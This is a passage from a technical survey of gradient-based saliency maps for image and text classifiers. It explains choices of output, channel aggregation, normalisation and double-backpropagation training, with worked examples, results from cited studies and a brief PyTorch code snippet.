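| Logit difference | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Log-probability of class 1 | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Loss, if class 1 is correct | $-(1-p)$ | −0.5 | −0.018 |
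| Loss, if class 2 is correct | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | $1-2p$ | 0 | −0.964 |

The probability gradient fades as the model becomes confident, and at $z = 4$ it has only a fourteenth of its strength at $z = 0$. The summed gradient is nearly at full strength at $z = 4$ and vanishes at $z = 0$, because there one log-probability rises exactly as fast as the other falls. Yet at $z = 0$ a tiny change to the input could tip the prediction either way. The loss gradient fades only when the model is both confident and right.

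The logit difference avoids both problems. It equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so its gradient is always $\nabla z$. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates the advantage with a prediction that rests on two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore computes attributions for the log-odds.

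The fading is often harmless for a single image, because it shrinks every pixel's score by the same factor. The ranking of pixels stays the same, and dividing the map by its sum cancels the factor. The fading matters when someone compares unnormalised maps of different images, averages gradients over several inputs, or uses the gradient in a training loss. Rounding also causes problems at extreme confidence, because 32-bit arithmetic stores $p$ as exactly 1 once $z$ passes about 17.

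### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the gradient of a probability is a weighted sum of comparisons between the chosen class and each of the others:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\sum_{k\neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

If brightening a pixel raises the "dog" and "wolf" logits equally, it doesn't change the comparison between those two classes. Other classes with negligible probability have little effect on the gradient of $P_c$. Dividing this gradient by $P_c$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, which is the negative of the loss gradient when $c$ is the correct class. Dividing it by $P_c(1-P_c)$ instead gives the gradient of the log-odds. These four gradients are scalar multiples of one another, so their absolute values form the same map once normalised. The logit gradient $\nabla S_c$ doesn't compare classes and can rank the pixels differently.

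The summed log-probability has yet another direction in general:

$$\nabla\sum_k \log P_k = \sum_k (1 - K P_k)\,\nabla S_k.$$

It is zero when all $K$ classes are equally likely, which for two classes is the case $p = 0.5$.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people who ask why an image was given one label usually want to know why it wasn't given another. In their opening example, a network shown a photo of a black-footed albatross gave a probability of 0.221 to albatross and 0.731 to northern fulmar. They made GradCAM maps for albatross and blurred the regions marked as evidence against it, which should have raised the albatross probability. It rose to 0.835 with a map of the probability but fell to 0.013 with a map of the logit, because the bird's features counted for both species and more for the fulmar.

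Language models show a similar disagreement. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their importance to a generated token, varying only the output being explained. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The paper attributes this last result to the factor $P_c$ by which the two gradients differ, but a positive factor can't reorder the scores of a plain gradient at a single input. The reordering must have another cause, such as a method that combines gradients from several inputs, each with a different $P_c$.

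An example in Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, fits this reading. GradCAM's maps for probabilities and log-probabilities were barely distinguishable, but the maps differed for a variant of GradCAM that adds up gradients along a path of images.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to logit gradients. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit. The softmax doesn't change, because the extra factor cancels:

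$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c.$$

The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input, so its loss and loss gradients are also the same. But each logit gradient has changed from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

For example, let a classifier have two inputs and the logits

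$$S_{\text{dog}} = 3x_1, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = x_1.$$

At $(1,\ 1)$ the logits are 3 and 1, and the probability of "dog" is 0.881. The gradient of the dog logit is $(3,\ 0)$, so the map correctly gives $x_2$ a score of zero. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits raises them to 13 and 11 and leaves the probability at 0.881, but the gradient of the dog logit becomes $(3,\ 10)$. The map now gives $x_2$ a much higher score than $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ cannot affect the prediction. Adding $-3x_1$ to both logits instead makes the dog logit constant, so its map is zero everywhere even though the prediction still depends entirely on $x_1$.

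The other outputs give the same gradients in all three versions. The logit difference is $2x_1$ in each, so at this point the probability gradient is $(0.21,\ 0)$, the loss gradient for a dog is $(-0.24,\ 0)$, and the summed log-probability gradient is $(-1.52,\ 0)$. Any $\nabla g$ that the logits share cancels from the summed log-probability gradient for any number of classes, because the weights $1 - KP_k$ in its formula add up to $K - K = 0$.

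*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the same trick works on VGG19, a standard full-sized ImageNet classifier. Lerma and Lucas summed the activations in the top left position of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. GradCAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class being explained was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities didn't change. Nobody could detect the change to the network from its predictions, and further training wouldn't remove it, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term.

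Lerma and Lucas suggest that two ordinary training runs could also end up with different shared terms by accident, but they give no example. There is some reason to expect large accidental terms to be rare. In a standard classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The cross-entropy updates to these weights sum to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the classes' weights at its small random starting value. The shift argument proves that the predictions don't determine a logit map, but not that the logit maps of ordinary networks are arbitrary.

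Loss gradients aren't fully determined either, if we allow tiny changes to the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret add $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 1. They also point out that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so noise from training can easily dominate it.

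### An implicit model of the data

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often trace the object in the photo. Srinivas and Fleuret's proposed answer is that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. They read the logits as a probability density over images and classes together,

$$p_\theta(x,\ y=c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total equal to 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax for the probability of a class given an image. If the classes are equally common, the density of images within class $c$ satisfies

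$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid y=c) = \nabla_x S_c(x).$$

On this reading, the logit gradient is the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. It need not be the direction in which the network becomes surer of the class. Rearranging the softmax formula separates the two:

$$S_c(x) = \log P_c(x) + \log\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}.$$

The first term, the log-probability, concerns the classification. The second is, up to a constant, the log-density of the image regardless of class, and it absorbs any function added to all the logits. In the original dog-and-cat model, the gradient for $x_1$ is 3, of which 0.24 comes from the log-probability and 2.76 from the log-density.

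Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that logit gradients look orderly to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained networks to have a better or worse density, using a technique called score matching. It aims to match the gradient of the model's log-density to that of the real one. The real gradient is unknown, but an integration by parts removes it and leaves a quantity to minimise that involves only the model:

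$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 S_c(x)\big) + \tfrac12\,\|\nabla_x S_c(x)\|^2\Big].$$

The trace is the sum of the logit's second derivatives. Minimising the expression makes the logit flat at the training images and curved downward around them, so each image sits near a local maximum. Computing the trace exactly is too slow for images, so the researchers estimated it from the logit's average change when they added a little random noise to the image. They also had to penalise large values of the trace, because otherwise training collapsed and put an infinitely sharp peak on every image.

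They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The first was trained normally, and the second had score matching as an extra term in the loss. The third, "anti-score-matching", pushed the trace up instead of down to make the density worse. The fourth had only a penalty on the size of the logit gradient. To judge each implicit density, they started from random inputs, followed the logit gradient uphill to generate an image of a given class, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

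| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The maps changed as the hypothesis predicts. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks produced maps that looked smoother and more like the objects, and the anti-score-matched network produced the noisiest maps. The researchers also replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did best and the anti-score-matched one worst, and the order was the same on CIFAR-10.

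A second version of this test used each of the four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels it could do without. This result is consistent with the idea that such maps show where the objects are in the data, but harder to reconcile with reading a map as a description of one particular network.

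Score matching lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, but much of this loss came from the chosen settings. In a wider search, one setting gave 75.37% accuracy, and 85.64% of its generated images were recognised, both higher than in the main experiment.

The experiments show that training can make logit maps cleaner or noisier, but they don't isolate the density as the cause. Score matching also penalises the size of the gradient. In the main comparison, that penalty alone, which doesn't aim to model the data, gave more recognisable images than score matching and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Differences in smoothness could therefore explain both the cleaner maps and the noisy maps of the anti-score-matched network. An even bigger difficulty is that the ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit model of the data was poor in at least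 that respect. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would align the density with the data.

Logits hold a lot of information besides the class. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to rebuild photos from an ImageNet classifier's logits, and it recovered colours, textures and backgrounds. But the generator used all the logits at once, and the softmax preserves the differences between them, removing only their shared shift, which is one number out of a thousand. The reconstructions therefore can't show that the visual detail sits in the density term.

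*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) later revised the hypothesis. It considers the gradients of probabilities, which the shift can't affect, and separates the parts of an image that carry information about the label from the rest, such as an irrelevant background. It proposes that gradients look meaningful when the network responds to changes in the informative parts and ignores other changes. To test this, the researchers compared the input gradients of CIFAR-10 networks with the density gradients of a diffusion model, a separate network that generates images. As they trained the CIFAR-10 networks to be more robust to noise, the resemblance grew, peaked, and then fell along with accuracy. Gradients from ordinary networks looked quite unlike the diffusion model's, which counts against the 2020 explanation of why ordinary maps have structure.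 Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously explain why robust training has this effect.

### Logits against probabilities in benchmarks

Wang and Wang compared the probability gradient with the logit gradient on nine networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction of its gradient's sign. Following the probability gradient raised the correct class's probability and the accuracy more than following the logit gradient, which mostly raised the logit. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found the same pattern in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, after learning that Wang and Wang's experiment had allowed changes three times as large as their paper stated. However, this outcome is close to guaranteed, because the probability gradient is by definition the direction in which the probability rises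 fastest for a small step.

Their test on bird photos is more informative. It kept only the regions that a GradCAM map marked as favouring the second most likely species, and blurred the rest. The probability of that species, relative to the top two, rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with maps of the logit and to 0.776 with maps of the probability. Eriksson and colleagues found a rise from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759, respectively. But this test also scores the maps by probability, and Wang and Wang themselves conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object and probability maps at distinguishing classes.

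Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) avoid that problem in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by training networks to make predictions with a known cause. They stamped a pattern on some training images and gave those images a wrong label, so the network learned to assign that label whenever the pattern was present. A good map should highlight the pattern. They tested nine methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet by restoring the highest-ranked pixels to their clean values and checking whether the network stopped assigning the wrong label.

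GradCAM and similar methods did better when explaining probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and its relatives did better with logits, so the choice of output can change which method performs best. The plain gradient and its close variants gave results that varied between datasets on this test, though logits helped them cover more of the pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew, and they chose logits for plain gradients.

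Lerma and Lucas give the opposite advice. They suggest trying logits with GradCAM, because its probability gradients can vanish, and probabilities with path methods such as Integrated Gradients. The results in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) support their advice on path methods. On a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance, switching the paper's own method from probabilities to logits lowered its score in all nine combinations of dataset and network. The methods being compared ranked in the same order with either output.

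Evaluations that remove pixels and measure how far the output falls must also choose which output to measure. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a change in a logit measures a change in the implicit density, and they recommend tracking probability or accuracy instead. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does so for language models because a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. Many users never choose an output deliberately. PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final softmax, and Wang and Wang found that tools such as Captum therefore often explain the logit, even with methods designed for probabilities.

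## How are absolute gradients combined into one map, and what does normalisation change?

Backpropagation from a chosen output returns one derivative for every input value. For a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, these form a height × width × channel array with 150,528 entries. The finished map has only 50,176, one per pixel, so a rule must combine the three derivatives at each pixel into one number. Most users then rescale the map, sometimes without noticing, because plotting software often does it automatically. Both steps can change which parts of the image look important.

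### From three channels to one score

Take two pixels. The score's derivatives for red, green and blue are $(0.3, -0.3, 0)$ at pixel A and $(0.4, 0, 0)$ at pixel B. Here is what four common rules make of them, with $g_c$ for the derivative in channel $c$:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Change to the pixel that it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute value | $\max_c \lvert g_c\rvert$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | One channel moves |
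| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_c \lvert g_c\rvert$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | Every channel moves equally far, each in its best direction |
| Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{\sum_c g_c^2}$ | 0.42 | 0.4 | The colour moves a fixed distance in its best direction |
| Signed sum | $\sum_c g_c$ | 0 | 0.4 | All channels rise together |

Simonyan and colleagues used the maximum, which ranks B above A. Dombrowski and colleagues used the sum of absolute values, which ranks A above B. The Euclidean norm also ranks A higher, though only slightly, and the signed sum ranks B higher.

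The last column explains the difference. B has more effect if only one channel may change, because its red derivative of 0.4 is larger than any of A's derivatives. If all the channels may change, A has more effect, because raising red and lowering green both increase the score. The signed sum measures the effect of brightening the pixel. It is zero for A because the effects of red and green cancel, even though the network responds to the pixel's hue. The signed sum is the correct rule for a grey photo copied into all three channels, because the three values then always change together.

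The three unsigned rules rank two pixels the same way if one pixel's largest absolute derivative is more than three times the other's. This is because a pixel's sum of absolute values is between one and three times its maximum, and the Euclidean norm lies between the maximum and the sum. The signed sum can rank the pixels differently however large the ratio, because large derivatives with opposite signs can cancel to zero.

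Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, treat the choice of rule for combining channels as a separate step that many saliency methods share. They imagine a layer in front of the network that adds one constant per colour channel to every pixel, with all the constants set to zero. This layer doesn't change the output, but training could adjust its constants. The loss gradient for the constants is the sum of the gradient vectors at all the pixels, so each pixel's vector is its contribution to a training step. Taking the largest absolute entry of that vector gives the map of Simonyan and colleagues. If the entries are summed instead, those with opposite signs cancel.

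Rebuffi and colleagues prefer a norm for their own method because they also want maps of convolutional layers, where a location's contribution is a matrix rather than a vector. A norm counts positive and negative contributions alike, which they note makes the map less specific to the class, so they also offer a version that first sets negative entries to zero. In that version, A becomes $(0.3, 0, 0)$ and falls below B even under the Euclidean norm.

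In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no consensus on which rule to use for combining values into one map, so they tried ten. Four of these rules remove negative entries first.

### One score per word

A text model has the same problem with more numbers per part. If a word's embedding is the vector $e$, with several hundred entries, its gradient $g$ has just as many. The sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm work as they do for colours. The third common choice, the dot product $g \cdot e$, estimates how much the score would fall if zeros replaced the embedding:

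$$S(e) - S(0) \approx g \cdot e.$$

These rules can rank two words in opposite orders. Suppose that one word has the embedding $(2, 0)$ and the gradient $(0, 0.5)$, and another has the embedding $(1, 1)$ and the gradient $(0.2, 0.2)$. The first word ranks higher by gradient length (0.5 against 0.28), but the second ranks higher by dot product (0.4 against 0). Moving the first embedding along its second coordinate would change the score a lot, but shrinking it towards zero would have no first-order effect. Neither change is an edit a writer could make, because nearly all points in the embedding space, usually including zero, belong to no word.

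One reason to prefer the norm or the dot product for embeddings is that rotating the embedding space doesn't change them. The axes of the space have no fixed meaning, and we can rotate it without changing any prediction if we adjust the next layer to match. A rotation might turn a gradient of $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$. Its length stays 5, but the sum of absolute values drops from 7 to 5 and the maximum rises from 4 to 5. The dot product also stays the same, because the embedding rotates with the gradient.

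Many language models also split rare words into pieces, so the pieces' scores must be combined too. Adding them favours words with many pieces. Software often leaves these choices unstated. The documentation of AllenNLP's module, for example, gives no formula for turning an embedding gradient into a score.

### What the absolute value discards

Taking the absolute value discards the derivative's sign. In the chemistry test by Baehrens and colleagues, that sign separated toxic substructures from detoxifying ones, so with absolute values both kinds could have ranked near the top.

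The sign of the gradient is harder to use in photographs because it often depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. A network that recognises a digit equally well in black on white and in white on black may have opposite signs for the same stroke. Taking the absolute value treats the two cases alike, but the map then no longer shows whether a highlighted pixel should get lighter or darker to raise the score.

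The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 1 and −1 and we shrink the map by merging them, the merged pixel scores 1 if we take absolute values first and 0 if we average first. The 0 is correct for brightening both pixels together, but it hides the contrast between them. Simonyan and colleagues computed ten maps for each photo, from cropped and mirrored versions, and published their average. They took absolute values before averaging, so opposite signs could not cancel. A single backward pass on one version of the photo gives a rougher map than the ones in their paper.

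### Input units and colour standardisation

Most image classifiers don't receive raw pixel values. The software first subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation, $z_c = (x_c - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_c} = \frac{1}{\sigma_c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_c}.$$

Subtracting the mean when standardising the input does not affect the gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ does, so the gradient depends on whether the code differentiates with respect to the original pixels or the standardised ones. If all channels share one $\sigma$, this choice scales every entry by the same factor and leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged. Expressing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 255 likewise multiplies every derivative by 255.

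Unequal standard deviations can change the ranking. If the gradients of A and B above are for standardised values, and the standard deviations are 0.25 for red, 0.15 for green and 0.25 for blue, then the gradients for the original pixels are $(1.2, -2, 0)$ for A and $(1.6, 0, 0)$ for B. Under the maximum rule, this moves A from below B (0.3 against 0.4) to above it (2 against 1.6). The effect is small for ordinary photos, because the standard deviations in most ImageNet code are nearly equal (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). It can be large for satellite or medical images whose channels come from different instruments.

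Subtracting the mean does affect gradient times input, because it changes the input in the product. Arras and colleagues scaled their images to lie between 0 and 1 without centring them, and found that gradient times input did slightly worse than the plain gradient. They expected that centring would have helped, because it would have made the grey background of their images nearly zero, and so the product there nearly zero too.

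### Six ways to normalise

Normalisation comes after each pixel's channels are combined into one number. Let $m = (1, 2, 3, 4, 10)$ be a map with five pixels. The table shows the effect of six normalisations on $m$, and on the same map with the last pixel's score changed to 100.

| Normalisation | (1, 2, 3, 4, 10) becomes | (1, 2, 3, 4, 100) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.91 |
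| Divide by the maximum | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 1 |
| Divide by the Euclidean norm | 0.09, 0.18, 0.26, 0.35, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 1.00 |
| Clip at the 80th percentile, then divide by it | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Standardise | −0.95, −0.63, −0.32, 0, 1.90 | −0.54, −0.51, −0.49, −0.46, 2.00 |
| Replace by rank | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |

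Dividing by the sum, the maximum or the Euclidean norm removes a map's overall size but keeps the ratios between pixels, so the three versions differ only by a constant factor. The fourth pixel still scores four times as much as the first. Dividing by the sum gives each pixel's share of the total, which is easy to interpret but depends on the number of pixels. In a map with 50,176 pixels, the average share is about 0.00002. Dividing by the maximum sets the top pixel to 1, which suits a colour scale. Dividing by the Euclidean norm leaves only the gradient's direction, which helps when measuring the angle between two maps. All three divisions assume that the scores are non-negative. A signed map with entries 3 and −2.9 has a sum of 0.1, so dividing by the sum would give 30 and −29.

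Percentile clipping replaces every score above a chosen percentile with the score at that percentile. In the example, four of the five scores are at most 4, so the 10 becomes a 4. Clipping preserves ratios below the threshold but removes all differences above it, so the viewer can no longer tell whether the top pixel was slightly stronger than the fourth or 25 times as strong. Clipping a map with 50,176 pixels at the 99th percentile makes about 500 pixels equally bright, which is enough to cover a small object and hide differences within it that the viewer may have wanted to see.

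Standardisation subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It keeps the order of the pixels and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it moves the zero point, so a score of 0 means an average response rather than no response. The maps $(101, 102, 103, 104, 110)$ and $(1, 2, 3, 4, 10)$ have the same standardised version, although the strongest pixel is only 9% above the weakest in the first map and ten times as high in the second. The neural harmonizer, a method for training networks towards human importance maps, standardises maps at several scales.

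Rank normalisation replaces each pixel's score with the fraction of pixels that score no higher, so it keeps only the order of the scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues used it when measuring how fine-grained maps are, arguing that the sizes of gradients can be uninformative. They report that it showed clearer trends than dividing by a norm or a maximum. The average frequencies they published for different methods therefore describe ranked maps rather than raw gradients.

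They also warn that ranking is highly sensitive to small variations in the gradient, which is why they averaged over 1,000 images. For example, the map $(0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 10)$ has the same ranks as $m$, so its four practically irrelevant pixels are spread over most of the scale. If the gradient in an even patch of sky is nearly zero everywhere, its tiny fluctuations can add as much fine-grained variation to the ranked map as real differences on the object.

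### Outliers, faint maps and comparisons between images

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of one outlier. When the last pixel's score rises from 10 to 100, the fourth pixel's share falls from 0.20 to 0.04, although its derivative hasn't changed. On a linear colour scale, the first four pixels look almost equally black. Standardisation doesn't help much because the outlier also inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between the first and fourth pixels from 0.95 to 0.08. Clipping and ranking are unaffected by the outlier, so they also hide one that matters, such as a single pixel on which the network depends heavily.

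All six normalisations make it impossible to compare the strength of the response between images, because multiplying $m$ by 1,000 doesn't change any entry in the middle column of the table. In the two-input network from the first section, the absolute gradient was $(6, 3)$ at one input and, with softplus at $\beta = 10$, about $(0.015, 0.007)$ at another. Dividing by the sum turns both into $(0.67, 0.33)$, so the two maps look the same even though the score is about 400 times as sensitive at the first input.

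Unlike the faint gradient in that example, many faint gradients have the wrong proportions. Where the true derivatives are close to zero, rounding errors and minor irregularities of the network may account for most of the computed gradient, and normalisation scales them up to full brightness. For example, the gradients $(0.001, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$ are almost the same, since neither input has any noticeable effect. After division by the Euclidean norm they become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the two maps mark different inputs as important.

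Dividing by a very small norm can make the map change quickly, so the theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues about how fast a map can change excludes points where the gradient is very small. They call the division "merely conventional" because it doesn't affect the relative importance of pixels, but this holds only within a single map. If the gradient is exactly zero, normalisation divides zero by zero. Some programs prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the divisor, which also keeps the map dark when the gradient is small compared with the constant.

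A simple remedy is to divide all the maps in a comparison by the same number, or to print each map's sum or maximum next to it. Published figures often do neither. Arras and colleagues, for instance, coloured each map relative to its own maximum. They also blurred the maps they laid over the photo, with a spread of 2% of the image's size. Readers of such a figure can see where the response is strongest in each image, but can't tell whether it is strong. Losing the scale also causes problems when a normalised map is used in a training loss.

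### Effects on evaluation results

Some evaluations use only the order of the pixels, so most normalisations can't affect them. Simonyan and colleagues' entry in the 2013 localisation contest used the top 5% and bottom 30% of pixels. None of the six normalisations in the table would have changed its boxes, provided any clipping affected only pixels in the top 5%. The rule for combining channels could have changed the boxes, because it can alter the order of the pixels.

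Ghorbani and colleagues also compared maps by pixel order, using rank correlation and the overlap between the top pixels. But they still divided each map by its sum, because one of their searches for image changes that disturb the map works by lowering the scores of the originally top-ranked pixels. Without the division, the search could lower those scores by making the whole map fainter, which would leave the order of the pixels unchanged.

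Evaluations that use the scores themselves depend more on how the gradients are combined and normalised. Arras and colleagues measured this on computer-generated scenes of balls, blocks and cylinders, with questions such as what colour an object is. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns exactly one object, so they could check whether a map highlights it. Their network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. "Mass accuracy" is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. If the object has K pixels, "rank accuracy" is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on it.

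A single outlier can lower mass accuracy much more than rank accuracy. In a map of 100 pixels, suppose the object's ten pixels each score 1, one background pixel scores 10, and the rest score 0. The mass accuracy is $10/20 = 0.5$, but the rank accuracy is 0.9, because nine of the top ten pixels are on the object. Squaring every score lowers the mass accuracy to $10/110$, or about 0.09, and leaves the rank accuracy at 0.9.

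The plain gradient had a mean mass accuracy of 0.49 and a mean rank accuracy of 0.34. Both are far above chance, since the average object covers less than 3% of the image. The standard deviation was 0.35 for mass accuracy and 0.18 for rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues attribute the larger spread in mass accuracy to its sensitivity to a few extreme pixels. On three example questions that the network answered with very high confidence, 25%, 10% and 85% of the gradient's mass fell on the right object.

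The best way to combine the channels depended on the measure. For rank accuracy, taking the maximum absolute value worked best for every method that scores the channels separately, which supports Simonyan and colleagues' original choice. For mass accuracy, the best rules added up squares. The plain gradient did best with a rule that squares each derivative twice and then adds the results, which gives a sum of fourth powers. Doubling a pixel's gradient then multiplies its score by 16. This rule would do very badly in the 100-pixel example, so its success here suggests that the largest derivatives usually did lie on the right object.

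These results are probably slightly inflated, because Arras and colleagues chose the best rule for each method and measure on the same questions they used for the reported scores. They report only the best rule's scores, so we don't know how much a worse rule would lower them. The ranking of the explanation methods was largely the same for both measures, which makes it less likely that the choice of rule determined which method scored best.

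Yang and colleagues also used their planted-pattern test to compare signed scores with absolute ones. Absolute scores did better on all three datasets for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a third gradient method. Hooker and colleagues similarly saw an improvement when they squared the gradient before ranking pixels.

Choosing between absolute and signed scores made almost no difference for GradCAM. For Integrated Gradients and related methods, the benefit of absolute values shrank on datasets with darker images. Yang and colleagues recommend absolute scores for gradient methods and signed scores for Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the output only if they keep their signs. A benchmark that applies one convention to every method therefore puts some of them at a disadvantage.

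## How can a network be trained on its own input gradients?

To train a network on its own saliency map, we add to the loss a term that depends on the input gradient, then differentiate again, this time with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, called this double backpropagation. They minimised the usual error plus a term measuring how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, aiming to improve accuracy on new characters rather than to explain the network. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) describes their work as the earliest attempt known to its authors to penalise large derivatives with respect to the input.

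### Two backward passes

The simplest loss of this kind penalises the squared length of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x s\|^2.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $s$ is the output whose gradient we penalise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Drucker and Le Cun's version, $s$ is the loss itself. One training step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass computes $s$ and $L$ from the input.
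2. The first backward pass computes $\nabla_x s$, and the software records every operation it performs on the way.
3. The program computes the penalty from this gradient and adds it to $L$.
4. The second backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates them.

In PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, this takes a few lines:

```
x.requires_grad_(True)
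logits = net(x)
s = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).sum()
g, = torch.autograd.grad(s, x, create_graph=True)
penalty = g.pow(2).flatten(1).sum(dim=1).mean()
(F.cross_entropy(logits, y) + lam * penalty).backward()
```

Setting `create_graph=True` makes the software record the first backward pass. Without that record, `g` would be treated as a constant, and the penalty could not affect the weights. Summing the scores over the batch still gives each image its own gradient, as long as each image's score depends only on that image. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this condition.

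The second backward pass needs mixed derivatives, which measure how each entry of the input gradient changes with each weight. For a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights and 150,528 input values, a full table of these derivatives would have nearly four trillion entries. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise gradients at a network's internal layers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they point out that automatic differentiation never builds such a table. It computes only the combination of entries that the penalty requires.

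*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the forward pass and the first backward pass as a single network of twice the depth. Backpropagation through this network retraces the first backward pass, from input to output, and then the forward pass, from output to input. A training step therefore takes four passes through the layers instead of two.

### What ReLU hides from the penalty

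A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. It is easy to conclude that a gradient penalty can't train such a network. But the second backward pass differentiates with respect to the weights, and those derivatives are generally not zero. Take a single unit with one input:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b).$$

Wherever $wx + b$ is positive, $f = a(wx+b)$, and so

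$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = aw, \quad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2} = 0, \quad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial x} = w, \quad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w\,\partial x} = a, \quad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial b\,\partial x} = 0.$$

Let $a = 3$, $w = 2$, $b = -1$ and $x = 1$. The output is 3, the slope is 6, and the squared penalty $(aw)^2$ is 36. Its derivatives are $2aw^2 = 24$ for $a$, $2a^2w = 36$ for $w$ and 0 for the bias $b$. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the penalty alone moves $a$ to 2.76 and $w$ to 1.64, which lowers the slope to about 4.53.

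Yet lowering $b$ below −2 would remove the penalty altogether, because the unit would switch off at $x = 1$ and the slope would be zero. As a function of $b$, the penalty is a step, 36 above −2 and 0 below. It is flat on both sides, so its gradient does not move $b$ toward the drop. Etmann showed that in a ReLU network of any depth, a penalty on the gradient of a logit changes the weights but contributes no gradient to the biases.

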